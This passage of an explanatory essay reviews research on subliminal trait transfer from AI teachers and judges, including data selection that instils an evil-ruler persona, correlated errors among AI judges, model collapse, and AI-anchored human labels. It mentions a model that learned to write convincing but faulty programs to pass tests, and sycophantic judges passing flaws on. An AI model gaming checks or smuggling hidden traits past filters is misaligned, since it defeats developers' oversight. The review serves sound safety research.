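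Nearly all these experiments concern harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a real fault of AI judges, which is favouring answers labelled with a particular letter. The bias passed to the student in 7 of 8 models, with shifts from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10. The trait a student acquires may also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities, and tested 30 possible answers of each kind. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known flaw could therefore miss a related one in the student.

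### Traits passed on by choosing

The number experiments use an AI that writes, but Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that an AI that only judges can also pass on a trait. In their experiment, a student with no special preference wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a separate copy of the same model acted as judge. For each sequence, the researchers calculated how much more probability the judge assigned it with a system prompt about loving cats than with a neutral one. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these labels.

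The student's preference for cats rose compared with a control student's, and fell when the researchers reversed the labels. The same happened with lions, though the result for pandas was weaker. The judge hadn't written anything, so the signal must have come from its choices, each of which was only a pick between two sequences.

Developers normally collect AI feedback by asking a judge which response is better, not by subtracting the judge's probabilities under one prompt from those under another. Magistrali and colleagues describe their tests of judges that answer in words as preliminary. The experiment shows that preference labels can carry a hidden trait, but not how much an ordinary biased judge would transmit.

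Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, passed on traits without asking an AI to write or label anything. They started with an existing set of preference data and let a model choose which pairs to keep. Let p be a prompt, r⁺ the preferred response, r⁻ the rejected one, and s a system prompt such as "You really love owls." The score for each pair is

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

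The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the preferred response when it has the instruction about owls. The second measures the same thing without the instruction. A positive score means that the instruction makes the model favour the preferred response more strongly. Suppose the two responses explain how to repair a bicycle, and neither mentions a bird. Without the instruction, the model assigns the preferred response twice the probability of the rejected one. With the instruction, it assigns 2.2 times the probability. The score is ln 2.2 − ln 2, or about 0.10.

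The researchers removed pairs related to the target trait, kept the highest-scoring of the rest and trained a student on them without the system prompt. Students came to prefer particular animals, reply in a language that didn't appear in the data, or take on the persona of an evil ruler. The same pairs also worked on students with different architectures.

This happens because weak signals add up. The theory treats a system prompt and a pair of responses as two long lists of numbers, and the score measures how well they line up. Almost any pair lines up slightly with or against a love of owls. In an ordinary dataset these slight effects roughly cancel, but in a selected one they all point the same way. If each pair contributes 0.01 units towards the trait, along with random variation of about 1 unit, then 100 pairs contribute 1 unit, which is lost in random variation of about 10. With 100,000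 pairs, the total is 1,000 units and the random variation is only about 316.

Syla and Li's (2026) lecture notes, which share the paper's title, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe this as bringing out tendencies the student already has. On this view, the data push the student towards behaviour it learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it what an owl is or how an evil ruler talks. The theory also assumes that different models represent responses in similar ways, which would explain why data selected using one model work on another.

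As with the number sequences, a model can detect the signal that a reader would miss. Hu and colleagues' search method reliably detected the system prompt that had guided the selection when they ran it on real preference data selected in this way.

### Which pairs came from people

If people both wrote and ranked the responses, this method might seem to show that human data also carry hidden traits. Feng and colleagues applied it separately to four datasets and kept each one's original labels, so readers can check what people contributed. They selected for a love of owls and counted how many of the trained students' short stories contained an owl. The last column below is calculated from the number of pairs with a positive score.

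| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who chose between them | Pairs scored | Pairs leaning towards owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Forum members | Forum voters | 1,550,000 | 48% |
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit voters | 327,976 | 47% |
| HH-RLHF | AI models | Crowdworkers | 112,878 | 47% |
| OpenAssistant | Mostly volunteers | Volunteers | 32,939 | 42% |

People wrote the responses and chose between them in both Stack Exchange and SHP. Training on just the first 20 tokens of each response in selected pairs from these datasets still made students more likely to write about owls, which the untrained model did in only 0.5% of its stories. Human text and human choices can therefore serve as the material for hidden transfer.

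But the owl-loving model selected which pairs the students saw. It discarded more than half of each dataset and kept only about one in 42 of the Stack Exchange pairs. The model assembled a message about owls that the forum members hadn't sent, using accidents in what they had written and chosen, much as someone could spell out a sentence with letters cut from a newspaper.

The last column supports this reading. If human preferences generally leaned towards owls, more than half of the pairs would have positive scores, but in all four datasets slightly fewer than half do. This count ignores the size of the scores, so a minority of strongly positive pairs could outweigh the others. Still, it gives no sign that the complete datasets would teach a student to love owls.

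There is also no reason to expect such a sign, because the raters weren't chosen for liking owls. A trait that most raters share would be a better test. For example, OpenAI's early raters were mostly young and came largely from two countries, so they may have shared political or religious views. Researchers could calculate the same score with a system prompt describing those views and average it over all the pairs, without selecting any. An average clearly above zero on neutral subjects would suggest that the raters' choices contained a hidden bias toward those views.

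A model that filters human data can therefore act as an AI teacher even if the dataset contains only human words and choices. To avoid AI influence, a developer would have to check who or what selected the data as well as who produced it.

### Text in a human style

Experiments that use ordinary prose are closer to human teaching than those that use lists of numbers, but a trait is harder to hide in prose. In one version, a teacher model that strongly favours a country, religion or politician answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to that target. The trait passes easily between different model families. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a November 2025 post about this version, acknowledges that the transfer isn't strictly subliminal, because the filtered text still contains associations with the target. Students trained on data from a teacher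 that strongly favoured Stalin sometimes came to favour Lenin instead.

Feng and colleagues found some of these traces in answers by a teacher devoted to Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A newer AI filter rejected about half of the answers with such words, but only 2% of the others. When the researchers rebuilt the dataset with the newer filter, students trained at the lowest rank named Catholicism about half as often. So at least part of the transfer came from clues that a careful enough reader could find.

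People's writing also contains such clues, so transfer through prose is weak evidence that AI and human teachers differ in kind. If researchers had found the same effect with human authors, that would be stronger evidence against such a difference. *Training on Non-Political but Trump-Style Text Causes LLMs to Become Authoritarian*, a January 2026 experiment by Anders Cairns Woodruff listed on LessWrong's *Subliminal Learning* page, looks at first like such a case.

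Woodruff's training text came from an AI, not from Donald Trump or a human imitator. Woodruff had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from *Evolution*, an essay by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, in the style of Trump's tweets. The same model rated almost all the results politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. Woodruff still reported that models trained on the rewritten text became authoritarian.

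An AI model therefore wrote that text, working from a human original. GPT-4o-mini may have added more than style, such as phrasing that it associates with Trump's politics. The result also has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on an AI author. Models learn from human text that certain views often accompany this way of writing, so training them on the style may bring out the views. If so, tweets about evolution that a real person wrote in the same style would probably have a similar effect, but Woodruff's experiment didn't test this. The style is also obvious to any reader, even though its political effect isn't, so the signal is less hidden than one in a list of numbers.

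None of these experiments trained a model on neutral writing by people known to have a trait. The only evidence that people can't transmit traits in a hidden way is therefore that the effect is small between unrelated models, and an argument that transfer requires shared parameters, which is no longer strictly true.

### An experiment with human authors

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit 200 people who love cats and 200 who don't, matched for age, education, country and first language. Each person would continue 50 number sequences and answer 50 everyday questions unrelated to animals. Each group would produce 10,000 replies of each type, about as many as a student model trained with low-rank adapters needs to pick up a trait when an AI writes the sequences.

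Two AI teachers would answer the same questions, once with an instruction to love cats and once without it. One would be the student's own starting model and the other an unrelated model. The researchers would apply the same filter to every reply, remove any word associated with cats, and match the replies for length. They would then train students on each set with the same choice of settings, and calculate for each type of teacher

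transfer = (students of cat-loving teachers naming cats) − (students of other teachers naming cats).

The unrelated AI teacher is essential. Without it, a difference between the human and AI results could simply reflect the fact that the AI teacher and the student were the same model. The three figures would separate the possible explanations:

| Teachers that transmit the trait | What the result would suggest |
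|---|---|
| Only the student's own model | Hidden transfer at this scale depends on kinship |
| Both AI teachers, but not people | AI-written data have a channel that human data lack |
| Both AI teachers and people | The channel is shared, and teachers differ in how much they transmit |

Failing to find human transfer would be informative only if the experiment could detect a small effect. The typical gain between unrelated Pythia models was under one percentage point, so the researchers would need many training runs for each group. They should also train some students on a random mixture of data from both human groups to measure how much results vary by chance.

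Human teachers are harder to test than AI teachers because a researcher can give a model one trait and leave everything else unchanged, whereas people who love cats may also differ from others in ways that matching misses. If models trained on their writing name cats more often, the cause might be where the writers live or how they spend their time. Randomly assigning some participants to write as if they loved cats would remove this problem, but it would test the effect of pretending to have the trait, not of having it. Running both versions would show whether that difference matters.

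The experiment should then test a flaw instead of a trait involving cats, and have the teachers judge responses instead of writing them. Researchers could first use questions with known answers to find raters who tend to reward undeserved agreement. Those raters and a sycophantic AI judge would then compare the same pairs of responses on subjects where no user had expressed an opinion. If students trained on the AI's choices became more sycophantic and students trained on the human choices didn't, the AI judge would have passed on a flaw it shares with the human raters by a route they lacked.

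## Whether errors from AI teachers are harder to average out and correct

Suppose a developer hires 400 people to make 100,000 comparisons. Some choose padded answers too often and others choose them too rarely. If their leanings average 2 percentage points in favour of padding, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the dataset will lean towards padding by about 2 points, give or take half a point. If one AI judge makes all the comparisons instead, and its leaning is no more extreme than a typical person's, there is about a one in three chance that the dataset will lean more than 10 points in either direction.

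An AI judge can therefore do more damage than a crowd even if it is no more biased than the people in it. A defender of the difference-of-degree view can reply that hiring one person to make every comparison would be just as risky, and that a developer can use several AI judges. Using several judges helps less the more often different models make the same mistakes.

### The effective number of raters

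Suppose n raters score the same answer. Each rater's error has variance V, and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is V(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent raters would have variance V/m, so the n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table uses two illustrative correlations, which are not measurements of people or of AI models.

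| Raters | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.7 |

However large the panel, it is never worth more than 1/ρ independent raters, which is 10 when ρ is 0.1 and about 1.7 when ρ is 0.6. The size of the correlation therefore determines whether adding raters, a standard remedy, works. Going from one rater to ten removes about four-fifths of the variance when ρ is 0.1, but only about a third when ρ is 0.6.

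But a high effective number doesn't guarantee a correct majority. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, its majority ends up wrong on exactly those questions where shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. For example, members of one panel might be right 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% on the rest, while members of a second panel are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 30% on the last tenth. On both panels, a single member is right 75% of the time overall, and the errors have a correlation of about 0.12. But as the panels grow, the accuracy of the first panel's majority approaches 100%, while the second's approaches 90%.

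### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To measure shared mistakes, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time if their errors were unrelated. If they agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.5. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group made by other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

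Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same trend in a larger collection of models (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared many even when their companies and designs differed.

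Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, since each mistake would look like the same error in all 20 models.

Later studies applied the formula directly to AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. When they chose the better of two responses, the task closest to AI feedback, their errors had a correlation of 0.44, which made the nine judges equivalent to about two independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates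 Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5, but the most accurate commercial models shared more errors.

Unanimous agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than it would be among independent ones. In one of Kohli's tests, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all have given the same wrong answer.

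Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together were right 84.3% of the time, while the best of them was right 90.5% of the time on its own. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. But the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, and in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) agreement among different models was a better guide to the right answer than agreement among repeated answers from one model. It is often worth adding a second or third model, but seldom worth adding a tenth.

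### How far human raters share errors

Kohli's questions were mostly about whether one sentence follows from another, and they came from datasets in which 100 people had answered each question. Drawing ten of those answers at random simulates a panel of ten people, which can then be used for comparison. The human correlations below were calculated from the formula.

| Dataset | Correlation between AI judges | Nine AI judges are worth | Correlation between people | Ten people are worth |
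|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 5.8 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 4.0 |

On these figures, people's errors are much more independent than those of AI judges. But the "right" answer was whatever most of the 100 people chose, which hides the kind of error that worries sceptics of human feedback. If 60 people choose a wrong answer, this method counts them as correct and the other 40 as mistaken. Any AI judges that chose the true answer also count as mistaken, and as sharing the same mistake. The table therefore shows that people's answers scatter widely around the majority's, but not how often the majority is wrong.

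People do share errors on questions whose answers can be checked independently. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, a psychology experiment with 40 estimation questions, crowds' answers improved with size up to about 20 people and hardly improved after that. If people's errors had been independent and unbiased, going from 20 people to 80 would have halved the crowd's typical error.

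*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models on 568 questions about future events, and cited earlier work that put the figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Spiro didn't measure the human one on the same questions, and luck in how events turn out affects every forecaster's errors alike. If the events were coin tosses, forecasters who correctly gave each one a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

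Spiro's other comparison somewhat supports the idea that models inherit human errors. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to guess too high or too low in the same subject areas as the models. The correlation was 0.87, but it covers only five subject areas, so it could easily be a coincidence.

Even where AI errors are more correlated, one AI judge may be more accurate than a few people. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, split the average squared error of k combined estimates into

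bias² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k.

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The researchers asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. A single AI estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own ratings. Asking the same model again improved accuracy little. Combining people's guesses about the group's opinion also stopped improving accuracy after a few guesses.

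This advantage depends on the budget. Asking a large enough sample of the group must be more accurate, because the goal is to estimate the group's average. But developers often pay for only one or a few ratings of each comparison, and a consistent judge does best under those conditions.

### When students become teachers

A student model doesn't necessarily copy its teacher's mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller, less capable ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' average of 79.2%. The teacher missed some test questions that a student trained on the true answers got right. The student trained on the teacher's labels got 72% of those questions right too, evidently by drawing on what it had learned in pretraining.

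Student models improved more when their teachers' mistakes differed from their own. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but weakened to −0.35 after controlling for differences in accuracy. If accurate models are becoming more alike, a new student may be more likely to adopt its teacher's errors.

Problems can also build up when each student becomes the next teacher. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models on their predecessors' output and found that variety disappeared, an effect known as model collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rare cases disappear first because each generation sees fewer of them. Suppose a correct but unusual answer makes up 1% of a model's output, and the next model learns from 100 samples. There is a 37% chance that no sample contains that answer, in which case no later model can learn it from this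 chain of data. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer cases.

Common mistakes can become more common. In the earlier knuckle-cracking example, a judge that shared its student's error raised the myth's share of answers from 70% to 84%. If that student then judged another round of the same training, the share would reach 97%.

The usual reply to concerns about training on AI-written data is that developers can keep the human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which adding AI-written data to the original data, instead of replacing it, limited the damage. Rare answers in the human text then stay available to every generation of models, but so do its myths and other errors.

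Researchers still disagree about how serious the remaining danger is. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes both a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows and a critique that calls many of the catastrophic scenarios unrealistic. Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model could improve in every generation and still count as collapsed. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) instead looks for a decline on test questions that weren't in the training data.

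The most recent work focuses more on checking synthetic data than on avoiding it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data was much better for training than unchecked data, and sometimes better than a full human-written dataset. But *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that each remedy assumes the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the data or has reliable labels. Someone who collects text from the public web may meet none of these conditions.

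### Human labels that start from an AI's suggestion

Human raters can lose their independence too. To save time, many projects show annotators an AI's answer and ask them to correct it. Suppose each annotator accepts the suggestion without checking it in a fraction a of cases and labels the rest unaided. If the AI and the unaided annotators have the same error rate and err independently, the correlation between two annotators' errors is a², the chance that both accepted the suggestion. At a = 0.3, 100 annotators are equivalent to about ten independent ones. At a = 0.6, they are equivalent to fewer than three, about as many as the AI panels.

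*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied when people accept wrong suggestions. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more errors than those who could just reject it. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, and bonus payments made no consistent difference.

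Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more independent they would have been without them. Beck and colleagues do cite earlier work in which annotators' errors were more systematic when they corrected automatic labels than when they worked alone. They also warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality in these projects, since people who accept the same wrong suggestion agree with each other.

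A rater who privately asks a chatbot for help could have the same effect, and the developer might never know. Using different chatbots would help only partly, because they share many errors. Spiro looked for this kind of influence on the forecasting website Metaculus by following 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from the forecasts becoming more accurate in general. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. These skilled forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, but paid raters in a hurry may behave differently.

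### Which corrections reach a shared error

An AI judge's consistency makes its errors harder to average out but can make them easier to correct. A developer who finds that a judge favours padded answers can change one instruction and rerun all 100,000 comparisons. If 400 human raters had done the work, each would have to read the new guideline, and they would interpret it in different ways.

Rewording the question doesn't make one judge equivalent to several, though. When Kohli rephrased the question, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the judges' answers, the nine judges were still worth about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason before answering reduced this to 1.9. These results suggest that a developer can't remove unknown errors by varying the prompt. An instruction that names a particular mistake might still work, since none of these changes did that.

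Recruiting different raters can reduce errors that nobody has identified, provided the new raters don't share them. With people, this might mean hiring in more countries or having someone outside a conversation rate it. With AI judges, choosing models from different developers isn't enough. Kohli's panel was worth slightly less, 1.9, when it included only the best judge from each developer. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got better results by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing one or two with weaker models whose errors were less similar. Their measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and the majority vote became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. By contrast, all 32 judges voting together were worth only about two by Kohli's measure.

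Mixing people and AI judges may work better than enlarging either group. If the two groups' errors were unrelated, the best weighted average would add their effective numbers. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as 5.3 independent judges, so adding an AI panel that counts as 1.7 would bring the total to 7. The actual gain is probably smaller, because the AI judges learned from human text and ratings. Dung and Mai make a similar point about safety methods. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided.

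Neither approach helps with an error that every available judge makes and nobody has noticed, but comparing judgments with known answers can reveal it. This also takes less work for a single AI judge than for a crowd. A random sample of 100 checked answers gives the AI judge's error rate to within about 10 percentage points, and the result applies to everything it labels under the same conditions. Checking 100 answers from a crowd of 400 people would estimate their average error rate about as well, but at least 300 of them would have no answers checked.

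In the cases that matter most, AI judges can't replace most of the trusted answers an evaluation needs. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of trusted answers needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 1,000 trusted answers without the judge still takes at least 500 with it. Partial checks also leave gaps. For example, a model trained against two simple tests learned to write convincing but faulty programs. Correcting one measured fault can also worsen another, as when a length penalty made a model less accurate on trivia.

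Automatic checks can supply trusted answers in mathematics and code, but not on whether a reply is too flattering or too long. On those questions the developer has to rely on people's judgment, and if those people share the AI teacher's flaw, their answers will confirm its errors.
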